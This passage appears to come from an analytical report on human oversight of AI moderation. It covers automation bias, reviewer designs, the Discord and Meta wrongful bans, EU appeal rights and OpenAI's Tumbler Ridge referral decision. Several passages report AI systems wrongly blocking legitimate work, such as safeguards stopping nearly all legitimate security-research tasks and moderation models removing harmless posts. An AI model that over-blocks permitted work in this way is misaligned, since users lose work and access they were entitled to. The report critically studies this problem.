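Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI models that check code for security flaws, summarises research on two kinds of error this bias causes. People may follow incorrect advice, as when a reviewer bans an innocent user on the software's recommendation. They may also overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a reviewer reads only the highlighted messages and misses a threat elsewhere in the conversation.

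Reviewers seem less likely to correct an automated system when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An abuse queue would create similar extra work if reviewers could confirm a ban with one button but had to fill in a long form to reject it.

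Having people check a machine's work doesn't necessarily improve the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to bring gains when people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

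The same team's October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost all of them new:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI help does better than about 70% of people without it. A company that compared only these two groups would conclude that the partnership worked, even if the AI alone would have done better.

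The negative result in the 2026 analysis comes from 171 of its 1,955 measurements, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Results also varied widely between studies, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, while people audited only a small part of that work. So the averages can't predict how a particular abuse team will perform. To find that out, a company needs to test its software, its reviewers and the two together on the same cases.

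An evaluation of human review should count wrongful bans separately from missed abuse. A reviewer who can cancel a proposed ban but can't add one will never increase the number of wrongful bans. Such a reviewer might lower overall accuracy by dismissing correct flags, but still be worth having if the company cares most about not banning innocent users.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied a task much closer to abuse review, in which participants sorted security alerts with help from a simulated AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Some participants gradually accepted more of its recommendations and made decisions faster. Others, who had received misleading advice early on, kept checking and overruling the tool even after it improved. People also accepted advice more readily when it was worded assertively.

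The study doesn't report the number of participants or any effect sizes, and some participants were not professional analysts. Everyone reportedly saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have encountered an early error. The findings are plausible but don't show how common either pattern would be in a real team.

### Studies of content moderation

There is less evidence from moderation itself. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people recruited online played either a social media moderator or a military operator. Each watched a classifier label 14 images. In most groups the classifier made one mistake, always a false alarm, and the researchers varied how serious it was and when it happened. Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from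 1 to 5.

Across both settings, average trust was 2.72 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. The classifier had made one mistake in 14 in both cases, so its error rate does not explain the difference. Individual conditions differed significantly only in the military setting.

Late mistakes may still affect moderators. The experiment had 16 conditions, with only about 23 people in each. In the moderation setting, average trust was 0.55 points lower after a serious late mistake than after no mistake, but in such small groups that gap could be due to chance. The participants were also members of the public, and the experiment measured what they thought of the classifier, not whether they followed its advice.

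Malamas and Koutras found that early mistakes had lasting effects, while Freel and colleagues found that trust was lowest after late ones. The results may be compatible, because Freel and colleagues asked for ratings soon after the last image, while Malamas and Koutras watched behaviour over a longer series of decisions. In either case, a reviewer's recent experience is a poor guide to the software's reliability. The company could instead tell reviewers how often flags of each type have been correct.

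In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how advice affects moderation decisions by giving 50 participants real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. One group judged the disputes alone, and the other saw suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Without suggestions, participants showed five biases in favour of the more powerful side, for example when that side threatened a penalty or offered compensation. The suggestions weakened or removed most of these biases, but they also introduced a new one and strengthened another.

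The "AI" suggestions were in fact high-quality advice that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgements. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a model gives bad advice. It also had no group that saw the same advice labelled as human, so it can't separate the effect of the label from that of the advice. But it illustrates that unaided reviewers have biases of their own, which good advice can reduce.

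Live moderation that combines people and software also makes mistakes. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers independently judged each post in a set from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, so about one in six seemed safe to them. They also judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts to be unsafe, and concluded that harmful posts can get past the combined system. The results don't show whether people or software made the mistakes, and some of the disagreement may arise because the researchers and Bluesky interpreted its rules differently.

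### Judging before seeing the verdict

A company can reduce reviewers' deference to the software by having them decide before they see its score or recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The reviewer would read the payroll man's messages, record a verdict with a reason, and only then see the AI investigator's conclusion. Anyone who changed their verdict would have to say which piece of evidence persuaded them.

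Blind review isn't fully independent, because the reviewer still knows that some system flagged the case. Mixing in a few unflagged conversations would make the reviewer less sure of that and could also uncover missed abuse. Blind review also takes longer, especially when an account has months of history. A company could limit it to proposed bans and referrals.

Software can still help after the reviewer has decided. Kath and colleagues describe tools, modelled on ones for academic peer review, that check a reviewer's written decision for vague reasoning or a misunderstanding of the content. However, feedback from a persuasive model could also lead a reviewer to abandon a correct decision.

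### Showing evidence instead of a conclusion

An explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments where the AI gave explanations showed larger improvements over people working alone. Both findings can be true. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average score while making them worse on the cases where it is wrong.

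In the payroll case, the AI investigator's summary contained the accusation that the man sought access "without authorisation". A more useful file would quote his requests, link to the full messages, and state that a search of his conversations had found no contract and that the investigator had no access to his email. It should also include evidence in his favour, such as his request to work on a test copy of the server. The reviewer could then check each point in about a minute and would know which evidence was missing.

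The choice of evidence can still mislead reviewers. If an investigator selects ten incriminating messages from a thousand, a reviewer who sees only those ten will probably agree with the investigator. Reviewers need access to the rest of the conversation and enough time to check it.

### Seeded cases and second reviewers

Seeded cases can test reviewers as well as classifiers. Suppose a company adds 200 conversations that experts have found legitimate to the normal queue, without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers confirm 10 of them as abusive, their estimated error rate on legitimate cases is 5%, with a range of about 3% to 9%. If they confirm 40, the estimate is 20%, with a range of about 15% to 26%.

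The company could attach an accusing AI summary to a random half of the seeded cases. If reviewers made more errors on the cases with a summary, the difference would directly measure automation bias. For a team of 61 people, 200 seeded cases a day would mean three or four each and about 17 hours of combined reviewing time. Measuring one person would take longer, because a reviewer given ten seeded cases a day would need 20 working days to complete 200.

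Second reviewers can correct mistakes as well as measure them. The next table assumes that each reviewer confirms 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones, that each review takes five minutes, and that the second reviewer sees only proposed bans. The last column uses the costs given earlier.

| Review design | Correct bans | Wrongful bans | Share of bans that are wrong | Hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
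| One reviewer | 794 | 250 | 24% | 490 | 11,900 |
| Two reviewers must agree | 714 | 13 | 2% | 577 | 13,800 |
| A third settles disagreements | 786 | 24 | 3% | 604 | 11,300 |
| As above, but the second reviewer often follows the first | 790 | 131 | 14% | 591 | 12,100 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree prevents most wrongful bans but lets more abusers go. Adding a third reviewer to settle disagreements prevents almost as many wrongful bans and misses far less abuse. In the last row, the second reviewer knows the first one's verdict and approves half of the wrongful bans. On these figures, that arrangement costs slightly more than having one reviewer, so the second reviewer shouldn't see the first verdict.

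The first three rows also assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. Companies could make this assumption more likely to hold by giving the second review to someone with different knowledge, such as a biologist or a native speaker of the user's language.

### Time limits

Short time limits encourage reviewers to accept whatever the software suggests, because checking takes longer than agreeing. Suppose the company cuts each review from five minutes to one, saving about 390 hours a day. If the share of false flags that reviewers confirm then rises from 5% to 20%, another 750 people wrongly lose their accounts, and the total cost rises from 11,900 to about 14,700 even after counting the time saved. These error rates are invented, but a company could measure its own by giving random groups of reviewers different time limits for the same seeded cases.

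Giving every case the same time is also wasteful. A stolen-card case may take one minute, while a threat in an unfamiliar dialect may take an hour. Reviewers should be able to hand off a difficult case without missing a target. The company may still need a deadline for the whole process, especially if it has restricted the user's account while the case waits.

### Are AI systems already better than contracted reviewers?

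The argument that language models can match frontline reviewers starts with how companies organise the work. If contractors have to apply detailed rules quickly and without discretion, they lose most of the advantages that people have. A language model can read a long policy every time and doesn't get tired. It only has to do as well as an ordinary reviewer does in a few minutes, which may be far worse than what an expert could do with an hour.

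*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared a language model with human reviewers on cases that policy experts had labelled. The model nearly matched the reviewers, with accuracy within about 3.2% of theirs and F1 within about 0.5%, but these were internal tests. Taking the majority vote of three model runs closed most of the gap to a single human review, but not all of it.

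Meta says its language models made 13% fewer errors than people in internal tests. It also says its new systems stop 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, according to San Jose Inside. The scam figure is evidence of wider coverage, but it doesn't show that the software would beat a reviewer on the same case, because people may never have looked at those attempts.

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the accounts it consulted don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered. Nobody outside the company has verified the result. An average could also hide a higher error rate in some languages. Suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language, while a model is wrong 8% of the time in languages that account for 90% of decisions and 15% of the time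 in the rest. The model's overall error rate is 8.7%, so it makes 13% fewer errors than the reviewers overall, but 50% more in the languages it handles worse.

Meta employees described such problems in interviews with the Guardian, relayed in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They said the AI systems misunderstand nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said some teams had lost a third or half of their members, which made it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. Anonymous employees can't establish how often the systems err, and some may fear for their jobs, but they see failures that an average error rate would hide.

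The model being tested may also differ from the one in use. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Any test of one model would need to be repeated on the other.

The clearest evidence favoring human review comes from *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which compared professional reviewers with several models that can interpret images and video. The task was brand safety, or deciding whether advertisers would want to appear beside a piece of content. People had higher F1 scores in every category, but the gap in recall was sometimes small. In one category, Gemini 2.0 Flash found 95% of the relevant content and people found 96%. Newer versions of the models have since come out, and judging what an advertiser would tolerate is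 different from deciding whether a user is dangerous.

It is therefore plausible that AI now beats typical contracted reviewers on some clearly written policies in widely used languages. The evidence is much weaker for unusual cases, less widely used languages and decisions about a person's intent. A company can settle the question for one policy by giving the same random cases to the model, to contractors under normal working conditions and to experts. A separate panel then decides the correct answers without knowing who gave which verdict.

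A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong in 8.7% of cases and the reviewer in 10%, and each judges every case separately. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 17% of cases, which the company can send to an expert. When they agree, they are wrong only about 1% of the time. But if both are wrong on the same 5% of cases, they disagree on less than 9%, and when they agree, they are wrong more than 5% of the time. Meta's models could well share errors with its reviewers, because the models learn from reviewers' past decisions.

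## Wrongful blocks and bans, and the right to contest them

Even an excellent reviewer can't protect users if the software acts before the reviewer decides. This happened at Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, when it wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts between May and early July 2026.

### How Discord banned people for posting chessboards

Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material. The system looks for similar images as well as exact copies so that it doesn't miss cropped or resized versions, but some similar images are harmless. In a statement on X, quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, Discord acknowledged that such matching can produce false positives. Users had reported bans for images of chessboards and of Minecraft inventories, the grids that show the items a player carries in the video game.

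According to Discord, a false match should only have paused the account's uploads while a member of its Trust & Safety team reviewed the image. A bug caused the system to ban the account instead and prevented it from lifting the ban automatically. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) describes accounts that stayed banned after being cleared, so some reviewers' correct decisions may have had no effect.

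It took both the matching error and the workflow error to ban innocent people, and the two need different remedies. The matching error alone would have left a chess player unable to upload images for a while. If only the workflow error had occurred, Discord would have banned people before review, but only for images that really matched harmful material. Halving the false matches would still have left about 4,200 wrongful bans, while a working pause would have prevented them all. Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed the workflow error, which happened after the classifier had flagged an image.

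GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* reports that, according to Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, the bug banned about 200 users over grid-like images in one weekend and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images. Even if the bug dates from 1 May, it had been banning an average of about 130 people a day, so the weekend that drew public attention was no worse than usual. The pattern was probably easier to recognise that weekend because users who compared their bans could see that they all involved grid-like images.

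Discord could have caught the problem much earlier by counting the accounts that were still banned after reviewers had cleared them. That number should always be close to zero, and Discord could check it without knowing what the images show.

Discord says it has reinstated everyone affected, but Windows Central notes that X users added a note disputing this. The 8,400 accounts are about 0.004% of Discord's monthly users, but that figure, like Meta's errors as a share of all posts, doesn't show how often a flag led to a mistake.

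### Complaints about Meta's account bans

Unlike Discord, which admitted its mistake, Meta disputes much of what its banned users suspect. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) relays several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

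Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. In a case like this, the software may correctly identify the material while the company wrongly blames the account's owner. If precision is measured only by whether the content broke the rules, such a ban would count as a success.

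Other users say they never learned why they were banned. *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026) describes Richard Pauwels, a retired firefighter, who said Meta banned him without identifying any post as the reason. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

These complaints can't show how often Meta makes mistakes, because only people with a grievance come forward. The same is true of the cases collected by Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship. Infobae reports that the group recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 on Meta in all of 2025. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) attributes all 657 to Meta, so the number involving Meta is uncertain. Some of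 the increase could come from more people knowing where to report.

Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the company's new tools make fewer mistakes than its staff, citing the internal tests discussed earlier. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new tools. But they still raise questions about Meta's appeals process, which should correct a wrongful ban whichever tool caused it.

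### Does anyone read the appeals?

Meta's published policy is that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Constantin writes that Meta announced in March that AI would play a larger role in handling appeals. Both could be true if software handles the first round of appeals and people decide only those that go further.

Many users allege that nobody read their appeals. Some told the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, that their appeals were refused within moments. A person could hardly have examined an account that quickly, so if these users are right about the timing, software probably made at least the first decision. Hanson waited a week, and either a person or software could have made the decision in that time.

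Repro Uncensored found a documented reply in only 98 of the 296 cases where users said they had appealed, and nobody knows whether a person wrote those replies. None of these sources gives the share of appeals that software decides alone. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing that share, along with the time reviewers spend on each appeal.

### What the Oversight Board decided

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) was its first decision on a permanent account ban. Meta referred the case after disabling an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, where two posts had shown a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board agreed with the ban. It received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had wrongly banned them, but it currently has no authority to hear their appeals.

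The Board nevertheless criticised how Meta bans people. Meta can disable an account after one "egregious" violation or after too many strikes, and its explanations of the two routes are hard to follow. It puts the threshold for a 30-day restriction on creating content at five strikes on one page and ten on another. The Board also found that Meta had no clear framework for deciding what is egregious, so reviewers could treat similar cases differently.

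Instagram also has few penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta had restricted this user ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. He could still post, which is how he made both threats. The Board suggested making such accounts read-only for a set period. For some egregious violations, it also considered a long but temporary suspension more proportionate than a permanent ban.

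On appeals, the Board said that users should be able to explain in writing why a decision is wrong, keep access to the reasons for the ban, and learn what part automation played. It does not consider an appeal effective if the same automated process reconsiders the same information. Suppose a classifier wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. If the appeal runs the same classifier on the same posts, it will probably reinstate almost none of them. A different model might reinstate some, but it would still need evidence such as proof that an account had been hacked.

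The Board wants companies to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially when a single violation leads to a ban. The focus on single-violation bans is important because software can label a harmless chessboard as harmful with high confidence, and so fail to flag it as an edge case. Companies would protect users better by sending every contested single-violation ban to a human reviewer, regardless of the software's confidence.

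Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these ideas as guiding principles instead of formal recommendations. Formal recommendations aren't binding either, but Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* commits the company to answering each one within 60 days. That commitment doesn't appear to cover the guiding principles. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

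An older case shows why a successful appeal should also lead to a correction in the software. *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups* describes a cartoon that Meta wrongly added to a bank of forbidden images. Its software then removed copies wherever it found them. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but Meta kept the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. Unlike Discord's system, which wrongly matched harmless images to harmful ones, Meta's made correct matches to an image that should never have been in the bank. A rule requiring Meta to check the entry after, say, three successful appeals would have prevented many of the later removals.

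### Restrictions that users can't see

People can't contest a restriction they don't know about. This applies to OpenAI's stricter setting for higher-risk accounts and to certain restrictions in Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic did not initially disclose. A person who gets a poor answer from a restricted model may conclude that the model is bad at the task, rewrite the question several times, or rely on the answer.

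The biology safeguard described earlier is easier to contest. When users are told that Claude has switched to a less capable model, they can reword the question, report a mistake or ask about verified access.

Hidden restrictions also make a company's complaint figures misleading. Suppose a classifier wrongly restricts 10,000 users. If they are notified and 5% complain, the company gets 500 complaints and can investigate. If they aren't notified, it may get hardly any complaints and conclude that the restriction is harmless. Reviewing a sample of the restricted accounts would reveal the errors, but someone would have to think of checking a safeguard that seemed to be working.

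The main argument for secrecy is that notices help attackers, because someone who learns exactly which request triggered a classifier can keep changing it until it passes. This is a good reason to withhold the score, the threshold and the flagged wording, but a much weaker reason to hide the restriction itself. A determined attacker can detect a restriction by comparing answers from several accounts, while an ordinary user is unlikely to try. A company could name the category of the restriction and offer an appeal without publishing the details. In a few cases, such as an active police investigation, even that might reveal too much, and the company could delay the notice.

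### Who pays for overblocking

The user suffers most of the harm from a wrongful ban. Commenters told the Oversight Board that they had lost income, friends and business contacts, and some couldn't download their own content. In its notice to Hanson, Meta warned that it would permanently delete all her information. If the company deletes an account before the appeal ends, it may also destroy the evidence the user needs to win.

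A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set its threshold too low. With the earlier weights of 10 for a wrongful ban and 40 for a missed abuser, it should ban when the chance of abuse is above 20%. If it counts a wrongful ban as only 1, because that is what the lost customer costs it, the threshold drops to about 2.4%, and it would ban people who were 97% likely to be innocent. It can also set the threshold too high, since much of the harm from missed abuse falls on victims. If it kept the 10 for a wrongful ban but counted a missed abuser as 4 instead of 40, it would wait until the chance of abuse reached 71%.

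Wrongful blocks also fall more often on groups whose legitimate activity resembles abuse. Security researchers are the clearest measured example, since GPT-6 Astra's standard safeguards stopped nearly all the legitimate tasks in OpenAI's test. Blocking them can harm people who have never used the model, because a flaw that a researcher can't confirm may take longer to fix.

Human rights investigators have a similar problem, because a video that documents an attack can look like one that celebrates it and be removed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, examined this in a 2019 paper with Witness and Syrian Archive. EFF also cites a 2020 report in which Human Rights Watch warned that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes such removals destroy. An appeal is little help if the person who posted the video has died or lost access to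 the account.

According to EFF, documents leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen showed that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%. If it were a false-positive rate, Meta would have been deleting more than three-quarters of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which is hard to believe. The figure is more than five years old, so it can't describe Meta's current systems.

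More recent figures still vary between languages. In the EU data discussed earlier, Meta reversed about four times as large a share of automated Facebook removals in Maltese as in Slovenian, though such rates are only a rough guide to accuracy.

Some differences are hard to measure because the labels are unreliable too. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Companies had hired few annotators who spoke these languages, and the languages keep changing.

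People who write in these languages may also get less protection from abuse. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that poor knowledge of a language or its context can lead to both too much enforcement and too little. A classifier might remove a harmless joke because it contains a violent word and leave up a real threat written in slang. Raising the threshold for removal would save more jokes but miss more threats, so the company needs better data and reviewers who speak the language.

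EFF also describes repeated misclassification of LGBTQ+ material as adult content, but it gives no error rate. The size of that disparity can't be determined without a comparison to similar material from other users.

### What EU law gives a banned user

EU law already requires some of what these users are asking for. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers hosting services, which store material that their users provide. A service that removes a user's material or closes an account because the material is illegal or breaks its terms must tell the user the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Exceptions include deceptive commercial material sent in large volumes, such as spam.

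Article 20 gives users of online platforms the right to complain about a decision, free of charge, for at least six months after it is made. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads its users' material to the public, as Instagram does. Platforms can't decide complaints solely by automated means, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the process. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body can't impose a binding solution.

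The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so these rules probably covered their appeal. The DSA allows Meta to tell a user that it won't review a decision again, but Meta also has to mention the outside options. The sentences Constantin quotes don't mention them, though the rest of the message may.

The DSA leaves several gaps. It allows software to issue the original ban without any human involvement, and most small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21. It also sets no minimum time for considering a complaint, so a company might claim to comply by having an employee approve hundreds of automated refusals an hour. Reviewers who defer to the software would add little protection.

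Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

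The two main disputes are about what counts as "significant" and "solely". Losing an account that supports a family business probably qualifies as significant, while losing a rarely used one may not. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an automated credit score can itself count as a "solely" automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a ban might count as solely automated if a reviewer nearly always accepts an AI investigator's verdict. However, the case was about credit, and a court would have to look at how the reviewers worked.

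These rights can also apply to hidden restrictions. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had failed to give proper reasons when it made a user's account harder to find in searches. In a related case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22. The user first had to notice for himself that his account was missing from the results, so a right to reasons is of little use if the company doesn't tell users about the restriction.

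### How far these rules reach chatbots

A social network clearly falls under Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA, but a private conversation with a chatbot fits them poorly. The company may store the conversation for the user, which could make the chatbot a hosting service, but the company doesn't normally show the conversation to the public. Features for publishing chats or sharing custom chatbots are closer to an online platform. This may explain why Anthropic's DSA report covers only some parts of Claude.ai.

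The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine adds duties to assess risks and publish data. It doesn't add the right to a complaint process, because Article 20 gives that right to users of online platforms. The GDPR applies more broadly because it covers a company's use of personal data to make a significant decision about someone, whatever the type of service.

The table below shows the likely position for a user in the EU. Courts have yet to settle many of its points about chatbots.

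| What happened | Reasons under the DSA | Complaint not decided by software alone, under the DSA | Human intervention under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large social network banned the account | Yes, with a few exceptions | Yes | Probably, if software alone made the decision and the loss is serious |
| A chatbot company banned the account over private chats | Only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service | Probably not | Probably, under the same conditions |
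| A chatbot blocked one reply | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |

The payroll man could therefore have a stronger right to a human decision if Instagram closed his account than if OpenAI closed his ChatGPT account, even if he depended on ChatGPT for his work. Outside the EU, he may have only the appeal that the company chooses to offer.

### EFF's demands and the case for acting first

In July 2026, EFF made eight recommendations, several of which go beyond the DSA. It wants companies everywhere to use automated tools to help human moderators without replacing them, and to have people promptly decide all appeals. Companies should also disclose when they use automation and regularly audit it for bias, particularly in less widely used languages and conflict zones. They should hold outside suppliers to the same standards. EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, whether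 openly or in effect.

EFF accepts that automation has benefits, especially in sparing moderators from traumatic material. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of content moderation standards that allow automated removals and suspensions when a company has sufficiently high confidence in their quality and accuracy. The principles don't define "sufficiently high", so a company would still need the error rates and consequences of errors described earlier to set a threshold.

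There are far fewer appeals than bans, which weakens the usual objection that having people decide every appeal would cost too much. At the earlier rate of ten minutes a case, Anthropic would have needed about 46 reviewers to decide its appeals from the first half of 2026, and about 1,300 to check all the bans in advance. The number of appeals might rise once users knew a person would read them, and spammers could flood the queue, but even five times as many appeals would need far fewer reviewers than checking every ban.

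The platforms have a stronger argument about the original decision. Meta told the Oversight Board that it needs to "remain flexible and respond swiftly to high-risk accounts". Meta may disable an account after one violation involving child sexual exploitation, a serious threat, high-risk drugs or human exploitation. If software finds a credible death threat, leaving the account active until a reviewer is free could put someone in danger. Chatbot companies have only seconds to block a dangerous answer, and EFF's first recommendation, read strictly, would prevent them from doing so automatically.

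But the need for speed mainly justifies a temporary measure. Suppose a review takes two days, and losing an account for that long does a legitimate user 0.5 units of harm. If an abuser could do 40 units of harm in that time, the company should suspend the account when the chance of abuse is above about 1.2%. For a spammer who would do only 1 unit, the threshold is 33%. Once the account is suspended, the user can't do further harm with it, so there is little reason to make the ban permanent before a person has looked at the evidence.

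This argument depends on timely review. If the two days become two months, a legitimate user loses much of what a permanent ban would have taken. The company therefore needs a deadline and enough reviewers to meet it. It should also keep the user's data until the appeal is over and give the user enough detail to respond. If the ban is for an alleged child abuse image, the company can't send the image back, but it can tell the user when and where it was uploaded. That might be enough for the user to show that a hacker was using the account.

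## Missed harm and the decision to call the police

Suspending an account stops a user from doing further harm with it, but protecting people the user might attack in person requires someone outside the company, usually the police. In June 2025 OpenAI considered reporting a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, but decided against it, and about eight months later she killed eight people.

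### The Tumbler Ridge case by date

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the user's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal article, based on anonymous sources, which reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. Its rule for referrals at the time required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company found no credible or imminent planning.

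The user turned to a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that between June 2025 and February 2026 she repeatedly talked with ChatGPT about building and using firearms, about explosives, and about fantasies of mass shootings. The magazine reviewed material from her chat history and spoke to unnamed sources. OpenAI did not answer its questions.

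On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Two days later, OpenAI asked the provincial government how to contact the RCMP, Canada's national police. According to the province's account in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), an official had met OpenAI on 11 February about a possible Canadian office, and the company never told the government that it might have evidence about the shootings.

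OpenAI publicly confirmed the 2025 ban on 20 February. Six days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found the account now. The company had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", so the killings can't have prompted that change. O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI had found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

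OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

### Which step failed

The two accounts went wrong at different points:

| Step | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the account | Yes, in June 2025 | No flag that OpenAI has disclosed |
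| OpenAI connects it to a banned user | Does not apply | Only after the killings |
| OpenAI tells the police | Considered it and decided not to | Only after the killings |

The failure with the first account came at the decision whether to refer it to the police, so a better classifier would have made no difference. It would have sent the same conversations to the same reviewers, who would have applied the same rule.

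That rule had a weakness that more careful reading could not have fixed. In June 2025 the attack was still about eight months away, so it probably wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI still used the phrase "imminent and credible" in April 2026, but its reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time in the conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. If OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account, it must be reading "imminent" more broadly than it did then.

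Detection did fail with the second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back missed her, and the company's monitoring of conversations apparently did too, or at least led to no referral. A better detector might have mattered, because a flag in the winter could have reached reviewers who were already using the more flexible criteria, though someone would still have had to decide to call the police.

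The ban also led the user to move to an account that OpenAI had not linked to the first, so staff lost sight of someone who had worried them. Keeping the first account open and watching it closely might have avoided this, but the company would then have kept serving a person it considered dangerous.

### What hindsight cannot establish

Judging the decision of June 2025 fairly requires knowing what the reviewers saw, even though the killings make it look plainly wrong. Most of the alarming exchanges that Mother Jones quotes date from September 2025 or later, so nobody reviewing the first account in June could have read them. More of the record should become public. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a US judge ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions, in lawsuits by victims, their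 families and the British Columbia government.

It's also unclear what the police would have done with a tip. They had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look for guns, or they might only have added it to their records on someone they already knew. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions unanswered questions about earlier police contact with the family over mental health and firearms. In July the province's attorney general said the criminal investigation and an upcoming coroner's inquest might answer them.

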